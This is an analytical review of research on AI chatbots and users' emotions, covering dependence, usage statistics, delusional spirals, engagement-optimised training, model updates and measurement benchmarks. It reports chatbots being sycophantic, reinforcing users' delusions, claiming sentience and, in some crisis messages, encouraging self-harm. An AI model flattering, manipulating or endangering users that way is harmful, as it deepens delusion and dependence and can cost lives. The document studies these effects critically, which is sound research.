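According to *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), many people first receive emotional support from AI while using it for something else. A woman asks ChatGPT to help with a tense email, mentions how angry she is with her colleague, and gets a sympathetic reply. She is pleasantly surprised, so the next time she is upset, she goes to ChatGPT instead of a friend. Shi and colleagues call this *path dependence* because an early choice makes the same choice more likely later and switching back harder.

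There is good evidence that such support is common. Shi and colleagues cite a nationally representative American survey in which about 25% of users had turned to AI for emotional support, and company reports that such support makes up about 3% of interactions with ChatGPT and Claude. Neither figure shows that people came across it by accident. Shi and colleagues' evidence for that is an analysis of a Reddit community for people with AI companions, many of whom said they hadn't been looking for one. But people who began such relationships by accident and then joined a community about them are hardly representative of users like the woman with the email.

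Shi and colleagues claim that AI exceeds people's expectations. They cite studies in which people were positively surprised by its replies and often rated them as more supportive than human ones. These studies don't show that the surprise changed whom people later turned to.

The strongest evidence for the change in preference comes from the 28-day ChatGPT trial in the previous section. At the start and end, participants said whether they would rather discuss personal issues with a human or an AI. Among people assigned personal topics, preference for humans fell by 10.3% and preference for AI rose by 11.6%. Among those who chose their own topics, the changes were 5.4% and 9.5%. Preferences hardly changed among people assigned impersonal topics. Because the researchers assigned topics at random, personal conversations probably caused much of the difference.

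However, those participants talked about personal matters because the researchers told them to. The people who chose their own topics are closer to the woman with the email, but they may also have planned to have personal conversations rather than drifting into them. In the same trial, Fang and colleagues detected no significant effects of the assigned conditions on loneliness, time with people, emotional dependence or problematic use. A person can say they would rather confide in AI and still see their friends as often as before.

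There is no direct evidence for the final step, in which the new preference becomes hard to reverse. The trial measured people's stated preferences after a month, but not whom they turned to afterwards. The Character.AI follow-up offers some support, because people who used chatbots intensely at the start later used them more for companionship, even after adjusting for their initial reasons for using them. But Character.AI is a service for chatting with characters, so this is weak evidence about people who came to a chatbot for help with tasks such as email.

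Experience with one chatbot may also affect how people see the next. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, surveyed 303 people who already had AI companions, then had 110 of them talk to a new, generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. At first they saw it differently from their own companions, but from the third week their views of the two grew more alike. People might re-create a familiar relationship with an unfamiliar system fairly quickly. Because all the participants already had companions, the study can't show how people form their first relationship with one.

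### Attachment, habit or addiction

Hwang and colleagues took some of their measures from addiction research. *Salience* means an activity dominates a person's thoughts and behaviour, *tolerance* means they need more of it for the same effect, and *withdrawal* means they feel bad when they stop or cut down. The last two involve change over time, so high scores in a single survey are weak evidence for them. Researchers would need to find that the same amount of conversation gives someone less relief than it used to in order to show tolerance, and they would need to follow people who stop in order to show withdrawal.

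Feeling attached to a chatbot is also different from being unable to do without it. In the follow-up study's first Character.AI survey, people agreed on average that they would be sorry if chatbots were no longer available (4.97 out of 7). Their average score for feeling out of touch when they hadn't used one for a while was 3.54, below the midpoint.

### How strong is the loop?

Folk and Dunn's results are the best evidence in these surveys for a self-reinforcing loop, because they include effects in both directions. But a loop can reinforce isolation without sustaining it. In an invented example, half of any unusual isolation remains after four months, as does half of any unusual chatbot use, and each raises the other four months later by a tenth of its own size, in standard deviations. Someone who started one standard deviation more isolated than usual would still be 0.14 above their usual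 level after a year, compared with 0.125 without the loop. For the isolation to last indefinitely, both effects would have to be five times as large.

The average frequency of social chatbot use did not change significantly over the year of Folk and Dunn's study. If a strong loop were drawing in a large share of users, the average should have risen, unless other people were cutting back just as fast. A minority of users could still be in such a loop. The usual cross-lagged models would be bad at finding them, because they estimate one average effect and assume that everyone returns toward a resting level. These models can't represent two stable states, such as those of the strongly amplifying system in the worked example.

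None of these surveys tests whether adapting to emotion matters. They measure how often people use chatbots, why, and how much they disclose, but not how the chatbot responds when the user's mood changes. Folk and Dunn could have found the same pattern if every chatbot had given everyone the same caring reply, as long as talking to it took the place of seeing friends. Shi and colleagues argue that flattery and memory strengthen people's preference for AI, but the trial they rely on didn't vary either. Yuan and colleagues come somewhat closer to a test by comparing Replika with voice assistants, which respond less to feelings, but people who want a companion probably differ from people who want help with simple tasks.

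Researchers could learn more by recording which version of a chatbot each person uses. Developers change a chatbot for all its users at once, so a change in how it responds to sadness would not depend on how any one user was feeling. Character.AI may have made such changes during the year-long study, but Zhang and colleagues couldn't tell because they had no access to its records.

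## Chat records, company data and case reports

Companies, unlike outside researchers, have records of which version of a chatbot each person used, what the person wrote and how the chatbot replied. So far they have mostly published counts of how often emotion comes up in these chats. A few people have given researchers their own chat logs, usually because something had gone badly wrong.

### How often people bring their feelings to a chatbot

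Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, used a language model to analyse over 3 million ChatGPT conversations without any person reading them. The model first answered five broad questions about each conversation, such as whether the user seemed lonely or dependent on the chatbot. If any answer was yes, it then answered related questions from a set of 20 narrower ones, such as whether the user expressed affection or the chatbot called the user "sweetie". The researchers checked each question against only a small set of examples, and they treat the answers as a rough description of how people use ChatGPT.

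In a preliminary sample of 398,707 conversations, most of these emotional cues appeared 3 to 10 times as often when people spoke to ChatGPT as when they typed. The main analysis covered Advanced Voice Mode, ChatGPT's mode for spoken conversation. It compared a random sample of the mode's users with "power users", who had each been among the mode's 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day.

Emotional use was rare even among power users. In a group of about 6,000 who mostly spoke English, most people showed a typical cue of emotional use in fewer than 1% of their conversations, or never. The cues appeared regularly only in the top tenth, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of all conversations. The whole group used one feature unusually heavily, so the figures don't show how emotional use is distributed across all ChatGPT users.

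Phang and colleagues also received 4,076 survey responses, 2,333 from the random sample and 1,743 from power users. The two groups gave similar answers, though power users were slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend. Few people in either group did. The researchers could compare survey answers with conversations for about 400 people. Those who called ChatGPT a friend showed more emotional cues in their conversations, so the automatic reading seems to detect something real.

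The researchers then followed power users for up to three months. For each person with at least 14 days of use, they fitted a straight line to the daily share of conversations that contained a given cue. Most lines were flat or sloped downward, and a small minority sloped upward. Some of the decline may come from how the researchers selected people, since someone picked on an unusually heavy day will probably use the chatbot less afterwards. A flat line could describe a man who never mentions his feelings or one who has sought comfort in 60% of his conversations every day for three months. The second man might be in a stable state of the kind the theory describes, but the slope would not distinguish him from the first.

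Emotional conversations are also a small share of the use of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) started with about 4.5 million conversations. After excluding those in which people mainly wanted a piece of writing, the company classified 131,484 (2.9% of the original total) as "affective", meaning that people sought coaching, counselling, companionship or relationship advice, or took part in romantic or sexual roleplay. Companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations.

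Other counts use different definitions. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of over 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which 1.9% of messages concerned relationships or personal reflection. The University of Michigan's *People are asking AI models for life advice* describes a later Anthropic analysis of a million Claude conversations, about 6% of which involved requests for personal advice. That 6% includes questions about job offers and money, so the higher figure doesn't mean that emotional use had increased. Relationships accounted for 12% of the advice conversations, or about 0.7% of all conversations.

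All these figures count conversations or messages, which makes emotional use look rarer than it would in a count of people. If someone asks for help with spreadsheets thirty times a week and talks about her divorce once, only about 3% of her conversations are emotional. The low percentages are therefore compatible with the survey in which about a quarter of users had turned to AI for emotional support.

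### Mood from the first messages to the last

Anthropic also checked whether users' expressed mood changed as they talked. It analyzed affective conversations, excluding roleplay, in which the user wrote at least six messages. A small Claude model rated the tone of the user's first three and last three messages on a five-point scale from −1 (very negative) to +1 (very positive). On average, the last three were slightly more positive than the first three. Anthropic found no clear negative spirals, which it calls reassuring.

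A system that strongly amplifies emotions should move two groups of users in opposite directions, which an average could hide. Anthropic's *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025) therefore gives the full distribution of changes. It has a single peak near zero, the most common result was no change, and large swings were uncommon. This is fairly good evidence that Claude did not sharply split its users within a single conversation. Plotting each change against the user's starting mood would be a better test for weaker amplification, because it would show whether people who began unhappy tended to become more so.

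The small average improvement is much harder to interpret. Anthropic acknowledges that people often open by describing a problem and then discuss it in more neutral language. Moods also tend to return toward their baseline on their own, which may explain part of the improvement.

The ratings also reflect only a message's tone. Anthropic instructed the model to ignore the subject, and gave the example of a person who feels peace when thinking about death, whose message should be rated as positive. A suicidal user who grew calm after deciding to die would therefore count as having improved.

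Anthropic also can't tell how users felt the next day, because its sample contains at most 1.15 conversations per user on average in any category, so almost everybody appears only once. It therefore can't distinguish a user who is recovering from one who feels a little better after each conversation but a little worse each month.

### Bidirectional belief amplification

The rare conversations that go badly wrong hardly affect such averages. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025) proposed a framework, *bidirectional belief amplification*, to explain how these conversations happen. A *folie à deux* is a psychiatric condition in which two people share a delusion and strengthen it in each other.

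Suppose a woman tells a chatbot she suspects her colleagues are against her, because they fell silent when she walked into the room. Human raters preferred agreeable replies during its training, so it answers that her suspicion makes sense. People favour information that supports what they already think, and this reply seems to come from a knowledgeable, kind outsider. She becomes surer of her suspicion and says so in her next message. The chatbot bases each reply on the conversation so far, which now includes her stronger claim and its own agreement, so its next reply goes further. As she comes to trust the chatbot, she may also spend less time with people who would disagree.

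This loop runs within the conversation and needs no retraining, because the developers have already made the chatbot agreeable. Dohnány and colleagues describe the agreeableness as a *proxy failure*, in which optimising a convenient stand-in, such as thumbs-up ratings, leads away from what people wanted, such as users' long-term wellbeing. Their framework also relies on ordinary human biases, whereas in the formal models of belief spirals a sycophantic chatbot can mislead even a perfect reasoner.

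The researchers tested the idea by having a small OpenAI model, GPT-4o-mini, play both sides of 300 conversations about a worrying event at work. The simulated users had different degrees of paranoia, and the chatbot had one of six personas, ranging from one that reinforced paranoia to one that asked questions. Over ten turns, paranoia on each side increased paranoia on the other. This mainly shows that the model, when playing the chatbot, becomes more paranoid in response to a paranoid user. Its behaviour when playing a user is weak evidence of how people would behave, because people can lose interest, talk to someone else or stop chatting.

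Dohnány and colleagues expect the danger to be greatest for people with certain mental health conditions. People with psychosis tend to form confident beliefs from little evidence. Socially anxious people may prefer a chatbot because it can't reject them, and then miss the contact with other people that would have corrected their fears. Two of the researchers report seeing similar patterns in patients with emerging psychosis and mania in British clinics, though such cases can't establish that a chatbot caused the illness.

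The framework is about beliefs, but a similar loop could form between a user's mood and a chatbot's tone. Dohnány and colleagues cite a study in which the emotional tone of a chatbot's replies affected how users rated their own mood. They didn't simulate the other half of the loop, in which the user's mood changes the chatbot's tone.

### The chat logs of 19 people who reported harm

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied 391,562 messages from 19 people's 4,761 conversations with chatbots. Some of these people volunteered through an online survey about chatbots and harm. Others came through the Human Line Project, a support group for people emotionally harmed by AI, and journalists referred a few whose stories they had investigated.

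The researchers excluded logs that showed no evidence of delusions, so every remaining log contains delusional thinking. The study therefore can't show how often chatbot users develop delusions, but it is useful for describing what conversations involving delusions look like.

One participant began by using a chatbot to write fiction and came to believe that it was a sentient version of one of the characters. Another discussed drugs, psychiatric misdiagnosis and new discoveries in physics with the chatbot, then tried to found a church. A third was in love with the chatbot and believed that OpenAI was committing genocide against sentient AI. This participant died by suicide while exchanging messages with the chatbot.

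To code the messages, the team drew up 53 categories from samples of the logs and later reduced them to 28. A Gemini model then read each message along with the three before it and scored how well each category fitted. When the researchers checked 560 messages themselves, they agreed with the model 78% of the time. The error rate varied widely between categories. Of the 133 messages that the model marked as expressing violent thoughts, the researchers confirmed only 82.

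Sycophancy appeared in more than 70% of the chatbots' messages according to the paper's results section, or more than 80% according to its introduction. The category is broad. It includes attributing great importance to the user or the user's ideas, for instance by predicting a multibillion-dollar invention, which the chatbots did in 37.5% of their messages. Moore and colleagues also counted summaries of what the user had just written, which appeared in 36.3% of messages, although good therapists summarize in the same way. They had no logs from people who came to no harm, so the study can't show whether 70% is unusual.

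After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to do the same within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. Conversations also continued more than twice as long after a romantic message from either side as after other messages.

The second finding doesn't establish that romance keeps people talking. The analysis adjusts for a message's relative position in its conversation. Halfway through a 400-message conversation, 200 messages remain, while halfway through a 100-message one, 50 remain. Anything that occurs mainly in long conversations will therefore seem to prolong them. Moore and colleagues accept that romance may hold people's attention, but also that people who talk for hours may eventually turn to romance.

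The chatbots responded inconsistently to users in crisis. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbots acknowledged their feelings in about two thirds of these cases, discouraged self-harm or referred them to help in 56%, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in about 10%.

### Which messages sustain a delusion

Because the logs record the exact order of messages, they allow a stronger analysis than counting. *The Dynamics of Delusion* used the logs of the same 19 people to estimate how much each delusional message raised the odds that later ones would be delusional, and how quickly that effect faded.

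Users had a strong but brief effect on the chatbot, and over three quarters of it was gone one turn later. The chatbot's effect on users was much weaker at first but faded more slowly, and after about two turns it was the larger of the two. The chatbot's effect on itself was the largest overall. On average, its earlier delusional messages roughly tripled the odds that its next one would be delusional, while each of the other influences raised the odds by a quarter to a half.

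So the chatbot kept these delusions going largely by staying consistent with what it had already written. This is closer to the fixed-tone system in the earlier worked example than to the one that amplifies each change in the user. It also suggests that starting a new conversation could be a simple remedy, since that would remove the earlier messages unless a memory feature brought them back.

However, the order of events is weak evidence of cause. If a man spends an evening discussing his theory of faster-than-light travel, his messages and the chatbot's will both tend to count as delusional until he changes the subject, which could look like lasting influence even if they are only staying on topic. A week without sleep could create the same false impression, and it wouldn't appear in the logs. An experiment that varied how a chatbot responds to people who are becoming delusional would settle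 the question, but letting them get worse to find out would be unethical.

### Two companies that trained on users' signals

Chat logs come from finished products and don't show how developers built them, but two companies have described that process. One of them, Chai, runs an app on which people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) set out to make these chatbots more engaging.

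They started with a language model they had trained on novels, because training on ordinary dialogue made it dull. They left this model unchanged and trained a second, much smaller one to predict what a user would do after each reply. For every message, the first model wrote several candidate replies, four in the standard setup, and the app sent the one with the best prediction.

For 30 days, Irvine and colleagues compared chatbots using three versions of the smaller model with a chatbot that didn't use one, giving each to a separate group of new users. They measured retention as the share of users who were active on day 30. The paper gives only relative changes, so a 30% increase would mean 13 in 100 users were active that day if the number would otherwise have been 10.

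| What the smaller model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in retention on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Even this simple method of choosing replies for their effect on users' behaviour clearly works. But the replies that made conversations longest were not the ones that most increased return visits. A platform that optimises for time spent may therefore end up with a different chatbot from one that optimises for return visits, and the two chatbots could affect users' emotions differently.

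Irvine and colleagues did not measure emotions. They assumed that people who stay longer and come back are enjoying themselves, which is probably true of many users of an entertainment app. But a lonely person who kept coming back and felt worse after each visit would also have counted as a success. The experiment also did not identify which qualities of the replies made people stay longer or return. One extra second of waiting for a reply shortened conversations by 3%.

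The smaller model accounted for only the user's next steps, but the company also compared versions by how many users they retained after a month. That comparison could select for versions that change users slowly, as in the simulations by Krueger and colleagues. Irvine and colleagues planned to retrain both models in turn on the latest conversations. Each new chatbot would then be trained on conversations with people whom the last one had influenced, which is the feedback loop that the theory of performative prediction describes.

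The second company is OpenAI, which trained its April 2025 update to GPT-4o partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update was sycophantic, but by OpenAI's own account it did well on the standard tests of the model's behaviour, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the users' response more weight than the testers' concerns and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

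OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night the company changed the chatbot's standing instructions to limit the harm. It then restored the previous version, which took about a day.

The trial was unlikely to catch the problem because it relied on the same kind of evidence as the new training signal. If people give a thumbs-up to replies that take their side, a more sycophantic chatbot will score better in a trial that counts those ratings. But the case doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings, because the update combined several changes, including to memory. OpenAI suspects that changes that had each looked beneficial alone caused the sycophancy in combination. Its account also gives no figures on how users felt. The company could learn more by comparing the tone of the same people's messages before, during and after those few days.

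### When the chatbot changes and the user doesn't

A sudden update that reaches every user at once is a natural experiment. Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, describes a study of two such updates, published by De Freitas and colleagues in *Nature Human Behaviour*. In February 2023, Replika removed erotic roleplay after the Italian data protection authority raised concerns about minors. In August 2025, OpenAI introduced GPT-5, which was reportedly colder and less sycophantic than its predecessor.

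The researchers classified 54,861 posts made in the two products' Reddit communities in the 30 days before and after each update. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% for Replika and from 20% to 33% for ChatGPT. Many people described a loss, writing that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". Of the posts about losing an attachment, about 20% for Replika and 15% for ChatGPT also mentioned mental health, using words such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

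These figures measure posts, so they don't show how many users were upset. Suppose a community normally has 1,000 posts a month, 130 of them negative. If upset users add 400 negative posts after an update and everyone else posts as usual, the negative share rises to 38%, the same as in the Replika community, however many people wrote them. People also complain when any product they pay for gets worse, although the language of grief suggests more than ordinary dissatisfaction.

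*“Death” of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) also found grief in communities of companion users. In its analysis, a user's reaction depends on whom they see as responsible, whether they think the loss is final, and how human the companion seems to them, so two people could react very differently to the same update. Even before GPT-5, power users in Phang and colleagues' survey reported slightly more distress than others at changes in the model's voice or personality.

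This is some of the best evidence that people can become emotionally dependent on a chatbot, but it is weaker evidence that the chatbot had been sustaining their mood. If Replika had kept a user happier than her baseline, losing the companion she knew should have returned her to that baseline. If she was grieving, her mood should have fallen below her baseline and then recovered. Either explanation would predict more negative posts in the first month. To tell them apart, researchers would need to know how she felt before she started using Replika and six months after the update.

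### What happens outside the chat

A chat log can show who first raised an idea, whether the chatbot agreed before or after the user became certain, and how the conversation escalated. But it can't show how the user would have fared without the chatbot. If a widower's messages grow sadder for three weeks, the chatbot may be deepening his grief or keeping it from getting even worse. Even a complete log would leave out what happened outside the chat, such as his daughter's visits or whether he had stopped answering her calls.

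Researchers can supply part of the missing comparison by asking people to stop using AI. Zhao and colleagues randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to go without AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. The two-week group became slightly less lonely than the one-day group (−0.10, p = 0.03), met more people in person and spent more time socialising. The participants knew they had given up AI, and some may have expected to feel better.

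However, the difference in loneliness persisted two weeks after people had resumed using AI (−0.16, p = 0.02). They may have kept up the contacts they had renewed. If ChatGPT had simply been pulling their mood toward some level, that effect should have returned when they started using it again.

Among the participants, 84% used AI most often for productivity. During the two-week break, some asked other people for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to a chatbot. If that is how the break reduced loneliness, the cause would be almost impossible to find in a chat log. The log would contain, for example, a request to fix a spreadsheet and a correct answer, without any emotional cue or mention of the colleague the user would otherwise have asked.

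## How to measure emotional change caused by a system

Chat logs leave out much of a user's life, so researchers need other ways to measure how a system changes someone's emotions. They also have to decide which changes are harmful, because the same change in mood can be good for one person and bad for another.

### Which changes count as harm

Ifländer and colleagues define an affective harm as an effect on someone's emotions that sets back their wellbeing, undermines their emotional autonomy, weakens their ability to manage their own emotions, or interferes with their ability to act as themselves. The effect counts even if the person doesn't see it as harmful.

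That last condition matters most for what they call *affective self-alienation*, in which a person's emotional responses gradually come to reflect the system's influence instead of the person's own history and values. Suppose a woman used to find quarrels with her sister so upsetting that she always made peace. For a year she discusses each quarrel with a chatbot that takes her side, and the quarrels stop bothering her. The calm feels like her own, and because emotions also direct attention, she may not notice how rarely her sister now calls. Ifländer and colleagues conclude that researchers can't rely only on what people report at the time.

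The definition is hard to apply, though, because friends, therapy and age also change what upsets people, and those changes feel authentic too. We can't tell from the woman's new calm, or from how it feels to her, whether she has grown wiser or lost something.

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, propose that a shift is welcome if it fits what the person wants for themselves. A *meta-preference* is a preference about one's own preferences, as when someone enjoys a film but wishes they didn't. People also have preferences about how they will change (one of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them) and about what changes them. Most people are happy to change by learning but object to manipulation. Carroll and colleagues' "safe shift" distance doesn't account for these preferences,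 so it can penalise a change that the user wanted.

Ashton and Franklin argue that meta-preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences, are more stable than ordinary preferences, but they concede that a system might change meta-preferences too. They were writing about recommender systems, but the idea extends easily to emotions. A shy man, for example, may want to feel less anxious at parties. Researchers could reduce the risk that the system has already changed such wishes by asking people about them before they start using it.

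Grief is a hard case for the definition of affective harm. Suppose a widow talks to a chatbot most nights and after three months grieves less than she would have otherwise. Her wellbeing has improved, but if her grief reflected how much she valued her husband, losing it early might be self-alienation. Her meta-preferences are more helpful here. If she said at the start that she wanted to sleep and work again but not to stop missing him, she would welcome better sleep but not numbness. What she wants may also change for good reasons as she grieves, so asking her once at the start isn't enough.

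Meta-preferences are a less reliable measure when a worry is justified. A man finds a lump on his neck, a chatbot soothes him, and he doesn't see a doctor. If researchers had asked him beforehand, he would have said that he wanted to worry less, so by his meta-preferences the change was good. Under the definition of affective harm, the change was harmful, because his fear was directing him to a real danger and losing it made him less able to act. Researchers could reach the same conclusion from his meta-preferences only if they asked what he wanted to calm him, since he would probably have chosen a doctor's examination over a kind tone.

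A mood scale can record that a man with a lump feels calmer, but not that he still has the lump. Researchers therefore need to ask people why they feel as they do, as well as how strongly.

### The no-system baseline

A baseline without the system has to come from other people, since nobody can use a chatbot and go without it at the same time. Comparing users with people on a waiting list measures the effect of having the chatbot at all, including any benefit from expecting it to help, while comparing them with users of a colder chatbot measures only the effect of warmth. Kirk and colleagues had a group who talked to the chatbot once, which is close to having no system. The odds of choosing to say goodbye to it were twice as high after a month of conversations as after a single conversation, though the researchers did not randomise this comparison.

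### Moods over many turns

*Detecting Emotional Dynamic Trajectories* (Tan, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) introduces ETrajEval, a test that tracks a user's mood throughout a conversation and so catches changes that a before-and-after comparison would miss. GPT-4o plays a user in one of 118 distressing situations and talks to the tested model for 40 turns after an opening exchange. In some runs, the user gets bad news partway through, such as an unflattering comparison with more successful peers at a family gathering. Another model rates the tone of the user's messages at each turn from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive).

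The test produces three scores. The simplest, Baseline Emotional Level, is the average mood over T turns, where s_t is the mood after turn t:

BEL = (s_1 + s_2 + … + s_T) / T

Despite its name, this is not an emotional baseline in the psychologists' sense, because it includes every temporary high and low.

For Emotional Trajectory Volatility, the researchers divide the mood scale into levels, e_1 to e_N, and estimate m_ij, the chance that a user at level i will be at level j one turn later:

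ETV = Σ ω(e_i) · (e_j − e_i) · (m_ij − m_ji)

The sum covers every pair of levels where j is higher than i. Each term compares the chance of rising with the chance of falling back, and ω weights improvements from low moods more heavily.

Suppose there are only two levels, 0 and 1, and the weight is 1. If an unhappy user has a 30% chance of cheering up each turn and a happy user has a 10% chance of becoming unhappy, the score is 0.2. If those chances are 90% and 70%, the score is still 0.2, even though the user's mood flips on most turns. The score therefore doesn't measure volatility in the ordinary sense. However, the same chances can show how quickly moods return to their usual level. In the first case they add up to 40%, so 40% of any deviation from the user's long-run average fades each turn. That figure would be more useful than the score for studying stable states.

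The third score, Emotional Centroid Position, consists of the average mood before each turn (C_x) and the average mood after it (C_y). Tan and colleagues interpret the gap between them as a sign of emotional consistency. But if the chances of each move are estimated by counting the moves in one conversation, the gap equals the last mood minus the first, divided by the number of turns. A steady improvement and a series of large swings would then get the same result if they had the same first mood, last mood and number of turns.

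In English, Kimi-K2-Preview had the highest average mood, at 49.0 out of 100, and the highest ETV, at 22.9. ChatGPT-4o was close behind at 48.9 and 22.0, and Mistral-3.2-24B was last at 33.9 and 15.9. When there was no bad news, the simulated users, played by GPT-4o, returned to a neutral mood fairly quickly. But all of them talked to a chatbot, so the test can't show how quickly they would have recovered without one.

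Text is also a poor measure of what users feel. A man who types "thanks, that helps" to end a useless conversation politely would count as having recovered. The automatic ratings agreed with human annotators about 90% of the time in English and 75% in Chinese, but the annotators were reading text too, so this agreement doesn't show that the ratings matched what users felt.

These scores treat a better mood as a better outcome, which would be a problem even if the ratings were perfect. *EmoTrace* (2026), a framework for psychological support conversations, includes a stage of "turbulence" in which a person's feelings intensify. If the widow finally talks about her husband's last days and cries, her average mood falls. The chatbot's score for the man with the lump rises as soon as he stops worrying.

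Pang and colleagues used a narrower measure that counts only relief from distress. Where v is the valence of the user's words, recovery from one turn to the next is:

R = |min(v_t, 0)| − |min(v_{t+1}, 0)|

The score is the change in valence over a turn, averaged over only the turns that began with negative valence. A change from −0.6 to −0.2 scores 0.4, and making a contented user happier scores nothing. The robot averaged 0.34 with its emotional readings and 0.15 without them. Negative emotions ordinarily return toward baseline, so the average would tend to be positive even if the robot did nothing useful. The difference between the two versions is more informative, but only five people took part.

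### Synchrony between user and chatbot

An affective loop should also be detectable in how the user's and the system's emotions move together. *Illusions of Intimacy* measured this in over 30,000 screenshots of companion chats posted on Reddit. A classifier scored each turn for eight emotions, and the researchers compared the user's and the system's scores in several ways.

One method, dynamic time warping, stretches or compresses one sequence of emotion scores until it fits the other as closely as possible, then measures the remaining distance. Real pairs of user and chatbot were closer than randomly matched ones. Another method, cosine similarity, compares the mix of emotions in a message with the mix in the reply. The similarity averaged 0.46, which the researchers tested against zero. This is a weak test because emotion scores are never negative, so even random pairs would average above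 zero.

A regression estimated how strongly these chatbots mirrored each emotion. When a user's joy score was one point higher, the chatbot's was 0.33 points higher on average. The corresponding increases were 0.17 for sadness and 0.11 for anger, so the chatbots mirrored joy about three times as strongly as anger.

Synchrony doesn't show who is influencing whom. For seven of the eight emotions, users were usually the first to express the emotion strongly, which suggests that the chatbots were following them. Both may also have been following the plot of a role-play. To find out whether a chatbot changes its user's emotions, researchers could fit a cross-lagged model to the emotions each expresses or, better, randomly assign the chatbot's tone.

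Experimenters could also give people different amounts of adaptation by limiting how far a chatbot can copy its user's style. Brandt (2025), in *Navigating the Synchrony–Stability Frontier in Adaptive Chatbots*, replayed real conversations with different limits of this kind. Smoothing and capping the changes in style raised the chatbot's consistency from one reply to the next from 0.54 to 0.88, while its match with the user fell by only 17%. The study measured the chatbot's style, not the user's feelings.

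### Emotional dependence

Most measures of dependence are questionnaires, and they differ in what they measure. The LLM-D12 has six items on dependence on the model for tasks and decisions and six on dependence on the relationship with it. According to *Adaptation and Validation of the Turkish Version of the Large Language Model* (2026), people rate each item from 1 to 6, and one of the task items is about feeling less confident making decisions without the model. A high score is not a diagnosis, and *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency* (2026) interprets the scale in line with the view that dependence doesn't inherently mean something is wrong.

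Other scales are closer to addiction research. *Development and validation of the conversational AI dependence scale* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a 20-item scale covering loss of control, withdrawal, use of the chatbot to change one's mood, and negative effects on life. An eight-item scale described in *Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Dependence, Anxiety, and Depressive Symptoms in University Students* has no clinical cut-off, so researchers can use it to rank people but not to identify who is dependent.

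A scale can also be highly consistent without being valid. In *Narcissistic traits and emotional dependence on large language models among adolescents*, 1,622 people answered five items, and the usual measure of how consistent answers are across items was 0.95 out of 1. The items might capture dependence well, or they might be five versions of nearly the same question.

Measuring repeatedly can show whether an effect grows over time. Every week, Kirk and colleagues asked participants about their reliance on a chatbot, such as whether they wanted to discuss problems with it between sessions and whether they acted on its advice. In the first week, people assigned to emotional topics scored 7 points higher than those assigned to politics, and in the fourth week they scored 10 points higher. Because topics were assigned at random, the growing gap is good evidence that emotional conversations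 increase reliance over time.

In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for dependence in what people write. They coded 114 chat histories, donated by 110 users of Replika and Character.AI, for 14 behaviours related to emotional overreliance. They coded harm separately so that they could check whether the two went together. At least one of the behaviours appeared in 63% of the histories, and harm appeared in 10.5%.

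Most of the coded instances behind the 63% were of two behaviours that need not be a problem: sharing details of one's private life and treating the AI as a genuine companion. Users turned to the AI for comfort in 16 histories and compulsively returned to it in only one. However, half of the histories with usable dates spanned only a few hours, which left little time for anyone to return.

Nguyen and colleagues also found that open models could detect 12 of the 14 behaviours satisfactorily, but they tested the models on samples in which one message in five showed the behaviour. In the real chats, only 32 of 12,726 user messages showed "emotional contagion", in which the AI's behaviour affects the user's emotions. If a detector caught 90% of such messages and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest, 82% of its warnings would be right in the test sample but only about 4% in the real chats.

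### Benchmarks of companion behaviour

Benchmarks test the chatbot instead of the user. Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025), in *INTIMA*, wrote 368 prompts covering 31 companionship behaviours and classified the replies as reinforcing companionship, maintaining boundaries or neutral. Reinforcing replies were much more common in all four models tested (Gemma-3, Phi-4, o3-mini and Claude-4). *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) found a similar tendency in 40 conversations between Replika and simulated users. Replika mostly expressed curiosity and care and seldom disapproval, though a user in danger may need someone to disagree.

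In *CompanionBench*, Liu, Chai and colleagues (2026) try to separate warmth from useful support. Each of 28 models talks for 20 turns with each of 500 simulated users, who reveal more about themselves only if the model responds well. In one example, a woman says she is terrified of getting married. The warmest reply tells her that the fear is normal and that she and her fiancé will be happy, and she becomes less open. A reply that recognises her fear of losing control over her life leads her to say more.

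These are some of the English results from August 2026. Three AI judges rated quality, and disclosure depth ranges from 0 (superficial) to 2 (deeply personal).

| Model | Quality (1–10) | Replies that earned disclosure | Average deepest disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 8.27 | 38.9% | 1.31 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.24 | 40.7% | 1.24 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.21 | 43.3% | 1.28 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 7.93 | 34.8% | 1.32 |
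| Qwen3-235B | 7.70 | 28.7% | 1.31 |
| GPT-4o | 5.83 | 12.3% | 1.16 |
| Doubao character model (older version) | 4.28 | 4.2% | 0.96 |

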